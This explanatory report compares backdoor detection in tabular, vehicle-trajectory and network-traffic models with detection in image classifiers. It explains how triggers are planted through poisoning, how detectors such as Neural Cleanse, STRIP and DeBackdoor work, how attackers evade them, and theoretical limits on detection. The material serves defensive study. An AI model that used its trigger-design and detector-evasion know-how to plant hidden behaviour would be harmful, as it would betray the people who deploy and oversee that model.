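# Detecting backdoors in low-dimensional and structured data compared with image classifiers

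## What a backdoor is and why fewer features might expose one

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a visual pattern, a set of values in a table or a manoeuvre on the road. On every other input the model works as its owner expects, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Most research on backdoors and how to find them concerns image classifiers. Banks, hospitals, network operators and carmakers also use models on other kinds of data, such as table rows, network traffic records and vehicle paths. These inputs often contain far fewer values than a picture has pixels, and they often obey known rules. Some researchers think this makes a backdoor easier to find.

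The standard image example is a sticker on a stop sign. In *BadNets* (2017), one of the first papers on the subject, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg started from 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs, relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained one model for each picture. The three models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unaltered images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without a backdoor. With the bomb as the trigger, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer with a clean model for comparison could have noticed by checking each class separately. The researchers also photographed a real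 stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In a table, the attacker builds the trigger from the data values, rather than adding something like a sticker to an image. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a borrower who wants a bank's model to predict that he will repay. Suppose he picks three columns, say loan amount, repayment term and years in employment, and sets each to its most common value. Each value looks normal, but no honest applicant has all three together. He writes this combination into a small share of the training rows, marks those rows as repaid, and later files an application with the same three values. This is an in-range trigger, made only of values that occur in normal data. When Pleiter and colleagues built triggers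 this way, nearly every triggered input got the attacker's answer in most of their tests, with at most 3% of the training rows altered. They also tried setting a value 10% beyond the column's normal range. The models learned that trigger more easily, but anyone who looks for outliers in the training data will find it.

The target output is the answer the attacker wants, which is "speed limit" in one example and "will repay" in the other. Three numbers describe how well an attack works. If the attacker has altered *m* of the *n* training samples, the poisoning rate is *m*/*n*. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target output. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes inputs whose true class is the target, since a model without a backdoor should also give them the target output.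 Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants a success rate near 100%, clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor, and a low poisoning rate.

Both examples are dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker changes the labels as well as the inputs. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their correct labels unchanged. This is harder to notice, and sometimes it is the only option. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of malware classifiers, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software supplies the label. Clean-label attacks usually require altering more samples. On a table of forest types, Pleiter and colleagues needed 37 altered rows for a dirty-label attack and 121 for a clean-label attack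 on the same network. Comparing the rates they report for the two kinds of attack can mislead, because they calculate the clean-label rate as a share of the target class alone. That class had 6,075 training rows, so a rate of 1% meant about 60 rows, or 0.016% of the whole training set.

### What the defender has to work with

Detection means three different tasks, depending on what the defender holds.

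In dataset inspection, the defender has the training data and looks for altered samples in it. A company that trains its own model on outside data can do this, then discard suspicious samples and retrain. In model inspection, the defender has a finished model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor, usually without having seen the training data. Guo and colleagues distinguish defenders who can read the model's internal weights from those who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Either kind may also have a small set of clean samples. In input inspection, the defender checks inputs one at a time for a trigger while the model is running. Each check must be fast enough not to delay the system, which is important in a moving car.

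Dataset inspection is impossible when the attacker trains the model, because he will not hand over the poisoned samples. This is common in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, explains that the programme concentrated on model inspection because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how those models were trained.

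The three tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake does. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector flags, and those items are training samples in the first task, whole models in the second and live inputs in the third. Discarding 2% of the clean rows in a large table does little harm, but rejecting 2% of honest loan applicants is more serious.

### The argument that some data favour the defender

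The argument appears most plainly in work on self-driving cars. A trajectory predictor uses a road map and the recent movements of the vehicles around a car to forecast where one of those vehicles will go next. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in such a predictor. They wrote that the defender has an advantage here over image classification and related tasks because "feature complexity and data set size are smaller" and the data have more structure than images. They make this argument in one sentence, to motivate the defences they tried, and do not measure any of the three properties against an image dataset. They warn that these defences, which include a check for vehicles that leave the road, may be brittle.

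That sentence contains three claims. A backdoor should be easier to find when the data have fewer features, when there are fewer samples, and when the data follow stricter rules. There are intuitive arguments for and against each claim.

With fewer features, the defender has less to search. If a trigger fixes three input values, there are about 4.8 billion ways to choose which three in an image with 3,072 values, but only 24,804 in a table with 54 columns. The defender must also guess the values themselves, which lengthens both searches, but the table's remains far shorter. The attacker also has fewer places to hide a trigger. In a second *BadNets* experiment, on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that was dark in every clean image. A table with a few dozen informative columns has fewer unused inputs of that kind. Text has far more possible inputs, and Reese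 and colleagues conclude that their number helps make traditional detection infeasible for large language models. Those models are also much bigger than the image classifiers in the same programme, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the input.

However, a column in a table usually carries more information than a pixel. Pleiter and colleagues point out that much of the information in an image lies in how neighbouring pixels relate, so a single pixel carries little information, whereas a single column can determine a prediction. In their forest data, high values of elevation consistently pushed a clean model towards one class. A defender who searches for small input changes that control the output will therefore find elevation, which is a natural backdoor, meaning one that nobody planted. Image models have natural backdoors too, and Reese and colleagues mention models associating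 cows with grassy backgrounds. But in a table with one dominant column, the search will almost certainly flag a false suspect, so its speed is of little help.

Normal values also make good triggers, because a row with three common values looks ordinary, while a yellow square on a stop sign is visible to a person. According to Pleiter and colleagues, the field has no agreed measure of how noticeable a change to a table is. *CatBack* (2025) describes a trigger that can involve any column of a table, whether numerical or categorical.

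With fewer samples, a person can read through a larger part of the dataset, and methods that compare every sample with every other remain practical. A small dataset may also force the attacker to poison a larger share of it. Pleiter and colleagues report their in-range trigger's weakest result on a table of only 100,000 astronomical observations, where its average success rate was 90% at a 3% poisoning rate. They attribute this to the small dataset combined with a high-capacity model, which is plausible, but they did not test the two separately. A larger poisoned share would help the defender because, according to NIST, cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it.

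However, poisoned samples are harder to detect statistically in a small dataset. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a set of 8,612 images contains 86 poisoned ones, while a table of 11 million rows contains 110,000. A detector that looks for a cluster of unusual samples has far more evidence in the second case, and 86 images are easier to mistake for chance. A small training set also helps only a defender who has it, because someone who bought just the finished model cannot read through the data.

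Strict rules about which data are possible seem to be the defender's most useful tool, because the defender can check them without knowing what the trigger is. For example, a check can test whether a car stays on the road or whether a patch of forest has exactly one soil type. Images have few such rules, since almost any arrangement of pixel values is a valid picture. NIST reports that attack methods from continuous data such as images often produce impossible inputs when applied to constrained domains such as network traffic. That finding concerns attacks that fool a clean model at run time, but a carelessly designed trigger would also produce impossible inputs.

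A careful attacker can also learn the rules and follow them. NIST describes a method that learns the constraints on a dataset and then moves each altered input back into the permitted range. Messaoud and colleagues required their trigger to be a manoeuvre that a real car could drive without endangering its driver. So the rules eliminate crude triggers but leave the ones that resemble normal data, which defenders would least like to face. How much the defender gains depends on how many good triggers remain, and on whether anyone has tested the check against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the trigger around it.

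### Small inputs are not the same as small datasets

The three properties do not always occur together in the datasets that researchers use most, so calling a dataset "tabular" or "structured" does not imply that it has all three.

CIFAR-10, a common image benchmark, has 50,000 training pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. The Forest Cover Type table has 581,012 rows and 54 columns (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Covertype*, 1998). Ten columns are measurements such as elevation and slope, and the other 44 are yes-or-no columns that encode four wilderness areas and 40 soil types, so each row records twelve facts about a piece of land. *HIGGS* (Whiteson, 2014) lists 11 million simulated particle collisions with 28 features each, seven of them calculated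 from the other 21. The trajectory data of Messaoud and colleagues come from nuScenes, a set of recordings from cars in Boston and Singapore, with 32,186 training instances.

| Dataset | Values per input | Samples | Rules a defender could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50,000 (training) | Range of pixel values |
| Forest Cover Type | 54 | 581,012 | One wilderness area and one soil type per row; valid ranges |
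| HIGGS | 28 | 11,000,000 | Seven features must agree with the other 21 |
| nuScenes | Recent paths of nearby vehicles, plus a road map | 32,186 (training) | Roads; limits of vehicle motion |

HIGGS has about 110 times fewer values per input than CIFAR-10 and 220 times as many samples. Forest Cover Type has 57 times fewer values per input and nearly 12 times as many samples. The claim about features therefore applies to these two tables, but the claim about dataset size is false for them.

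The trajectory data fit the argument only slightly better. The nuScenes training set is about two thirds the size of CIFAR-10's and almost four times the size of the whole traffic-sign collection in *BadNets*. Its instances come from only 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, so many of them must resemble one another, and there are fewer distinct situations than instances. The predictor receives about two seconds of movement for several vehicles and a description of the streets around them. This input may be simpler than a photograph, but it is hard to compare with the 28 numbers of a HIGGS row. Messaoud and colleagues use the phrase "feature complexity", which is less precise than a count of features.

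The rules that data must follow also vary independently of the number of features and the size of the dataset. Pleiter and colleagues also built a synthetic table of 100,000 rows with ten numerical columns and no categorical ones. It has fewer features than any dataset above, but a defender can check almost nothing in it except the range of each column. If a detector succeeds on HIGGS, a small dataset cannot be the reason, and if a check against the road map exposes a backdoor in nuScenes, the reason is the map and not the number of features. A clean test of any one of these explanations would vary the property it concerns and hold the other two fixed.

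## How detectors designed for images work

Researchers looking for backdoors in tables, vehicle paths or network traffic often start with detectors developed for image classifiers. Each detector relies on an assumption about the data that usually holds for images, so the assumption is easy to overlook until someone runs the detector on other kinds of data. The best-known methods date from 2018 to 2022. Attackers have since found ways around several of them, but new papers still use them as standard tests.

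### Searching a model for its trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) introduced a widely used form of trigger inversion, which searches a trained model for a small input change that sends most inputs to one class. Making a clean model classify every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign should take a large change, while a change no bigger than the attacker's sticker is enough in a backdoored model.

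The search adjusts two things, a pattern *p* and a mask *m*. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. An image *x* becomes

*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*

For each class *t*, the algorithm looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ · |*m*|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model *f* puts the altered images in class *t*. The second is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, multiplied by a weight λ. Wang and colleagues varied λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up in class *t*. After repeating this for every class, the defender has one mask size per class.

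The last step checks whether one mask is suspiciously small. The defender takes the median of the mask sizes and measures how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. *BELT* (2023), a later paper on evading detectors, writes out the anomaly index of the smallest mask:

index = |smallest − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The method reports a backdoor when the index is above 2. In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method also identified the correct target class each time, although in a model that recognised 1,283 faces it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets. The trigger it recovers may not resemble the real one. For one planted square of 3,481 pixels, the search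 found a working substitute about a tenth of the size in a different part of the image.

Neural Cleanse assumes that unpoisoned classes are far apart, so that only a planted trigger gives a small mask. This assumption can fail even for images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a recovered CIFAR-10 trigger that looks like an aeroplane and makes the model predict "airplane", and it also reports near-perfect triggers for unpoisoned classes. In tabular data, a natural backdoor such as elevation in the forest data could give a mask of size one.

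The search also needs inputs that can change gradually, as a pixel's color can. A column that records whether a patch of land has a certain soil type can only be yes or no. A defender can run the search on such columns anyway and round the result, but the rounded trigger may no longer work. Trajectory predictors usually output a path, so there is no fixed list of classes to search through and compare.

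### Why the index fails with two classes

The number of classes also affects detection. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face model but only 18% in a model that recognizes the ten handwritten digits, and they attribute the difference to the digit model having fewer classes. Many classifiers for tabular data have only two classes, such as "will repay" and "will not repay", or "malware" and "harmless".

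The index cannot work with only two classes. For example, mask sizes of 4 and 40 (numbers invented for this report) differ enough that the gap should be a clear sign of a backdoor, but the index cannot flag it.

- The median is (4 + 40) / 2 = 22.
- The distances from the median are 22 − 4 = 18 and 40 − 22 = 18.
- The MAD, the median of 18 and 18, is 18.
- The index is 18 / (1.4826 × 18) = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.6745.

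The 18 cancels, and the same happens with any other pair of unequal mask sizes. For example, sizes of 19 and 21 have a median of 20 and a MAD of 1, which again gives an index of 0.6745. If the sizes are equal, the index is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A two-class model can therefore never reach the threshold of 2, so when Neural Cleanse finds no backdoor in one, that is no evidence that the model is clean.

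A third class removes the ceiling on the index but makes the index erratic. With three masks, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes. Sizes of 36, 39 and 40 have a MAD of 1, so the smallest mask has an index of 3 / 1.4826, or 2.02. The detector would flag this model as backdoored although the masks are nearly the same size.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) addresses this problem by judging each class separately. The method takes a clean sample and finds the smallest change that moves it into the other class. It then applies the same change to other samples from the same class and measures the share that also move. The average of this share over all the samples is the expected transferability. In a clean image model, a change that works for one image fails on most others, while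 a backdoor allows one change to work for nearly all of them.

The threshold is always ½, and the reason is simple. For two random samples from one class, either both changes transfer to the other sample, or neither does, or only one does. One-way transfer is equally likely in each direction, so

expected transferability = ½ + ½ × (P(both transfer) − P(neither transfers))

The value exceeds ½ only if mutual transfer is more common than no transfer, so the defender needs no clean models for comparison. The experiments used only 20 clean images per class. Xiang and colleagues made 145 two-class problems from six image datasets. The version of their detector for faint changes spread over an image found 136 of 145 such attacks and flagged none of the 145 clean models. The version for patches found 103 of 105 attacks but flagged 14 clean models, a false positive rate of nearly 10%. A defender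 who does not know the type of trigger would run both versions and accept the higher false positive rate.

They suggest that the method would also work outside images, but they tested it only on images, and it could go wrong on a table. If a clean model decides by a single cut-off in elevation, the smallest change that moves one row across the cut-off also moves every row that was closer to it, which is half of them on average. The score is then almost exactly ½ with no backdoor present, and any overshoot in the search raises it. Categorical columns are harder still, because part of the mathematical argument assumes continuous data, whereas switching one soil type for another may move every row of a class at once.

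### Looking for altered samples in the training data

Two methods from 2018 inspect datasets using latent representations, the values in a model's internal layer for a given input. The model gives a poisoned stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, and the difference should show up in those values.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. They then treat each class separately:

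1. Record the latent representation of every sample labelled with that class, and subtract the class average.
2. Find the top singular vector, the direction in which these representations vary most.
3. Score each sample by the square of its position along that direction.
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned.

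The defender then trains a new model on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered images. After the removal, triggered images fooled the new model about as rarely as they fooled one trained on clean data.

The extra half is a safety margin, but it also means that more clean images are removed. If the defender expects 250 poisoned images, the algorithm removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, about 7% of the training set. The algorithm never checks whether a class looks suspicious, so it removes the same number when nobody has attacked the data. A defender can therefore use it to clean a dataset, but not to find out whether there was a backdoor.

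Tran and colleagues also prove that the method is guaranteed to succeed if the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Smaller poisoned shares are harder to find because the required distance grows as the share shrinks, from about 11σ at 5% to about 24σ at 1%. The method may also work at smaller distances, since they did not try to find the best constants. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on an attack that keeps poisoned images close to genuine ones. Each class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. For most pairs of classes the method found none of the 100, even though it was given the class to examine.

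Whether the method works on tables depends largely on the type of model, since decision trees have no internal layer to record. When Tran and colleagues ran the method directly on pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Raw data might work better for tables, whose columns contain less irrelevant variation than pixels do, but a trigger with in-range values barely moves a row. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS (2018) also objected that Tran and colleagues had not checked whether harmless outliers would cause the algorithm to make mistakes, and a table of loans will contain some very unusual honest borrowers. The method handles each class separately, so it does not need many classes, but a trajectory dataset has no class labels, so a defender would first have to sort the recordings into groups.

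Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, analyze the activations of the network's last hidden layer. They group the samples by class, compress the activations with independent component analysis and split each class into two clusters with *k*-means. The algorithm always returns two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. One test compares the sizes of the clusters, because a clean class tended to split into roughly equal halves while a poisoned class gave one small cluster. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, and the researchers suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The slowest test retrains the model without the suspect cluster and checks whether the new model agrees with the labels of the removed samples.

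Activation clustering works with two classes. Chen and colleagues poisoned a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to some positive reviews and labelling them negative. The poisoned reviews formed a separate cluster.

The method assumes that a clean class has no strong subgroups. Chen and colleagues report success with classes that did have subgroups, but the silhouette threshold has not worked as well elsewhere. According to *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), it missed more than half of the attacks on one large image network because the scores fell below the threshold, even though the clean and poisoned images were clearly separate in that network. In lending data, a class of reliable borrowers might contain students, pensioners and the self-employed, and any small group among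 them could be mistaken for poisoned data. On network traffic, *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) found that three clusters fitted the data better than two, and the method failed.

### Checking inputs while the model runs

STRIP is a form of input inspection. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with, say, 100 clean images and watch the model's predictions. A clean picture of an 8 blended with a 3 or a 5 gives varying answers. If the 8 carries a trigger that works on every image, the answer stays the same. The detector measures this variation as entropy, averaged over the *N* blended copies:

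*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ Σ *y* log₂ *y*

Here *y* is the probability the model gives each class for each copy. Low entropy suggests a trigger. The defender chooses a false positive rate and, using only clean inputs, sets the threshold at the entropy below which that share of them falls. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image of objects and traffic signs in the tests. It missed 1.85% of digits with a small square trigger, more than the overall figure of "less than 1%" in the paper's abstract. With ten copies per image, the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the prediction itself.

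Blending two images leaves both partly visible, but "married" and "single" have no obvious blend, and the average of two vehicle paths may run through a building. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words, and a defender could do the same with columns in a table. But a row has few columns. If each column has an even chance of being replaced, a three-column trigger stays intact in only one copy in eight, so predictions vary for triggered rows as well as clean ones. If the defender replaces one column in five, the trigger stays intact in about half the copies, but a column that dominates the prediction is kept in 80% of them, so predictions for clean rows hardly vary either.

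Entropy has less room to vary in two-class tasks, where it can reach only 1 bit, than in ten-class tasks, where it can reach 3.3 bits. Tests on digits suggest how low entropy could make detection difficult. Clean digits had an average entropy of 0.196, against about 1 for CIFAR-10, and when Gao and colleagues asked for a false positive rate of 0.05%, the calculated threshold was below zero. Entropy is never negative, so a detector with that threshold would flag nothing.

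STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on any input. Gao and colleagues report that STRIP withstood an attacker who tried to equalise the entropy of clean and triggered inputs, but they concede that a trigger confined to certain source classes may evade it. Triggers that differ from image to image break the same assumption, so Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) returned to examining internal layers in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*.

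Beatrix, a detector by Ma and colleagues, multiplies the values in a layer (its features) in pairs and collects the products in a table called a Gram matrix. It repeats this with higher powers of the values. From a small clean dataset it learns which products are normal for each class, and it flags an input whose products are too far from the normal ones for its predicted class. The products capture how features occur together, which an average would miss. Beatrix also does not assume, as some earlier detectors did, that the features follow a normal distribution. Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of them did not. Against triggers that vary between images, Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

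Beatrix does not require pixels or many classes, so it could run on any neural network that classifies table rows. However, it starts from Ma and colleagues' observation that triggered images and genuine images of the target class never overlap in pixel space. With an in-range trigger, triggered and genuine rows can overlap. If a triggered row is identical to a genuine one, no detector can distinguish them from the row alone.

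### Removing the neurons a backdoor uses

Fine-Pruning, another method from 2018, is meant to remove a backdoor without first detecting one. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the defender runs trusted clean data through the model and deletes the neurons that stay inactive, until accuracy falls to a chosen limit. Further training on clean data then restores some of the lost accuracy. The defender assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that normal inputs do not use. That is plausible for a yellow square on a stop sign, but less so for a trigger made of common values, because normal rows often contain those values and activate the neurons that respond to them.

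Small networks may also have few neurons to spare. Wang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning quickly damaged their traffic-sign model. They also tried deleting only the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger. In the face model, the layer they pruned this way had only 160 neurons, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 81.4% before the backdoor stopped working. Pruning a different layer solved the problem, but a small network for tabular data may not have another suitable layer.

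### Detection in image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have spent years designing triggers that violate these assumptions. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that searching for a small patch misses triggers that change the style of a whole image. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse failed to find its backdoor whichever class the attackers chose as the target. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) still uses Neural Cleanse as one of its tests. Its version fixes the weight on mask size, which Wang, Yao and colleagues varied, and adds a term that favours smooth masks. A backdoor that evades one configuration may not evade another, so such results are hard to compare. The smoothness term would also be meaningless for tabular data, because the order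 of columns is arbitrary.

Newer detectors do much better in published comparisons. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a buyer who can run a model but not look inside it, and who has only a few clean images. The buyer chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a warp, and the program searches for the most effective trigger of that type using simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger, makes small random changes and keeps those that work better. Early on, it also keeps some that work worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a trigger that no small change can improve.

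DeBackdoor guides this search with a smooth version of the attack success rate, because a slightly better trigger may not yet change any prediction, which would leave the rate itself unchanged. For each image, it subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the target class to get δ, then averages 1/(1 + e^(−λδ)) over the images. It reports a backdoor if the score is above 95%. In the tests, 32 clean images were enough, and the search took about a minute per class on one graphics processor.

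The table gives some of the results. The first figure in each cell is the share of backdoored cases detected, and the second is the false positive rate. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for the older methods from an earlier paper.

| Images | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, works on all classes | 90% / 0% | 89% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
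| CIFAR-10 | Patch, works on one class | 7% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 88% / 4% |
| Traffic signs | Patch, works on all classes | 100% / 0% | 97% / 1% | 100% / 0% |
| Traffic signs | Colour filter, works on one class | 4% / 5% | 11% / 5% | 74% / 4% |
| ImageNet subset | Natural feature, works on one class | 0% / 3% | 8% / 5% | 100% / 0% |

The older methods still find the kind of backdoor they were designed for, but they are nearly useless when the trigger works on only one class. The trigger in the last row is the closest image equivalent of an in-range trigger, because it is an ordinary feature of clean photographs, such as a green meadow behind a ram. Neural Cleanse and STRIP fail on it, which suggests that normal-looking triggers are a problem for these detectors in any kind of data, not only tabular data.

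If one model in a hundred had a backdoor and a detector with a 4% false positive rate caught every one, about four out of five of its alarms would still be false.

DeBackdoor also separated clean models perfectly from models with two kinds of trigger that vary between images. For one of these, LIRA, the average score of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs was between 59% and 93%, well above the clean models' 10% to 16% but below the 95% threshold. A buyer with no other models for comparison would not know to lower the threshold. The buyer must also guess the right type of trigger. Popovic and colleagues compare their program to antivirus software, which can miss a kind of attack that is not yet on its list, and an adaptive attacker would try to invent one.

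The detector's weakest result on patches was for the smallest images. On a public set of 2,000 test models, it ranked every backdoored model above every clean one for three of the four datasets, a score of 1.0. For handwritten digits, which have 784 values per image, it scored 0.9 on patches, where 0.5 is chance. Some patches were large enough to redraw the digit, and other digits are easy to turn into an 8, so the search found effective triggers in clean models too. This is a natural backdoor, like elevation in the forest data. Having fewer values to search did not help, because a larger part of the input could change the answer.

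In other respects, the approach suits tables better than its predecessors. It tests each class separately, so in principle it could work with only two classes. It doesn't need gradual changes, so it could try soil types one at a time. The type of trigger would be defined by a few columns and a value for each. However, Popovic and colleagues tested the approach only on images.

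## What theory says about feature spaces, model classes and detection

Image detectors fail when an attacker breaks their assumptions. Since 2022, researchers have proved several results about whether a detector can work without any assumptions. None compares tables with images directly, but each depends on a quantity that may differ between the two, such as the number of possible inputs or the complexity of the model.

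### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in the ImageNet training set and kept the correct labels. The resulting model was more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In a second example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ImageNet model trained on unaltered data answer "tennis ball". In both cases, a small addition to the input can change the model's answer. The only difference is that someone planted the hats on purpose, which the training data do not record. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that backdoor detection is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attack.

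Existing detectors make such assumptions, often without stating them. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small trigger, so it may miss a larger one such as a hat. Another method assumes that poisoned samples never improve accuracy on clean data, but clean-label attacks can violate this. A third assumes that every feature the model needs occurs in more samples than the attacker can alter. Its guarantee covers only a limited number of poisoned samples, because many useful features of real data are rare. This method might suit a large table with a few common categories better than it suits photographs.

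Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on samples with a given feature, after training on exactly *k* other samples that have it. The feature's strength is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the effect of one more such sample. To estimate the strength of a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

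On the forest table, this measure might avoid falsely flagging elevation. Thousands of rows have a high elevation, so adding one more changes the model little. But a rare soil type found under only one kind of forest could be as strong as a planted trigger, and the defence would then delete the rows that contain it.

### Counting the possible samples

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Clean samples follow one probability distribution and poisoned samples another. With probability ½, the attacker replaces a share γ of the training data with poisoned samples, and the detector must determine whether this happened. Guessing gives an error probability of ½.

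They define four types of detector, each with at least as much information as the one before.

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact distribution of clean samples |
| 3 | The training data and the exact distributions of clean and poisoned samples |

Type 0 detectors inspect the model, and type 1 detectors inspect the dataset. A type 2 detector has more information than any real defender, so detection that is impossible for it is also impossible in practice.

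A universal detector must keep its error probability at or below a chosen level α for every pair of distributions that the test allows. Pichler and colleagues allow any pair whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, so a small β makes detection easier for the defender.

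Their first theorem concerns the alphabet size *A*, which is the number of different samples that could occur, counting the label as part of the sample. A table with three yes-or-no columns and a yes-or-no label has an alphabet of 2^4, or 16. A type 2 detector can reach error α only if the number of training samples *N* satisfies

*N* ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β*A* − 1) · ln(1/(2α)))

For an error of 5% (α = 0.05) and β = 0.1, ln(2α) is −2.30 and ln(1/(2α)) is 2.30.

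- With 1,000 possible samples, the bound is −1.15 + √(1.33 + 99 × 2.30), or about 14 training samples.
- With 10^12 possible samples, it is about 480,000.
- For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels in 256 shades of grey, it is above 10^943.

The proof works like the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. Suppose all *A* possible samples are equally common in clean data. The attacker secretly picks β*A* of them at random and draws all the poisoned samples from that list. Until an entry is drawn twice, the poisoned dataset looks exactly like a clean one. Repeats become likely only after about √(β*A*) draws, so if there are a hundred times as many possible samples, detection requires about ten times as much training data.

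Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for real datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible samples | Training samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| LISA traffic signs | 256^307,200 | 10^369,904 |
| ImageNet | 256^150,528 | 10^181,252 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256^3,072 | 10^3,697 |
| MNIST | 256^784 | 10^942 |
| MNIST in black and white | 2^784 | 10^116 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^21.86 | 10^9 |
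| Heart Disease (patients) | 10^13.51 | 10^5 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | 10^1 |

They conclude that universal detection is infeasible for all but the smallest tables. Iris has 150 samples, and the exact bound for it is about 60. Adult has about 49,000 rows and would need at least a billion.

Passing the bound does not mean that detection will work. With 14 samples and a poisoning rate of 1%, there is an 87% chance that the dataset contains no poisoned sample at all. A second theorem gives a number of samples that is always enough. A type 2 detector with error α exists if

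α > 2*A* · exp(−2*N*γ²(1 − β)² / *A*²)

For the alphabet of 1,000, with the same α and β and a 1% poisoning rate, this comes to about 65 billion samples. The two theorems do not settle the cases with sample sizes between 14 and 65 billion.

### What this means for small tables

The size of the alphabet in the first theorem depends on both the number of columns and the number of values each column can take. Removing a column makes the alphabet smaller, so the theorem seems to support the claim that fewer features help the defender. But a table with few columns can still have a larger alphabet than an image. A HIGGS row has 28 numbers, which take up 896 bits if each is stored as 32 bits. A black-and-white image of a digit has only 784 bits, so by this measure the table is harder to defend than the image.

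Even one continuous feature makes the alphabet infinite. The theorem then gives an error probability of ½ for every finite dataset, which is no better than guessing. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the alphabet finite, but detection on a single column of 64-bit numbers would still need about two billion samples at α = 0.05 and β = 0.1.

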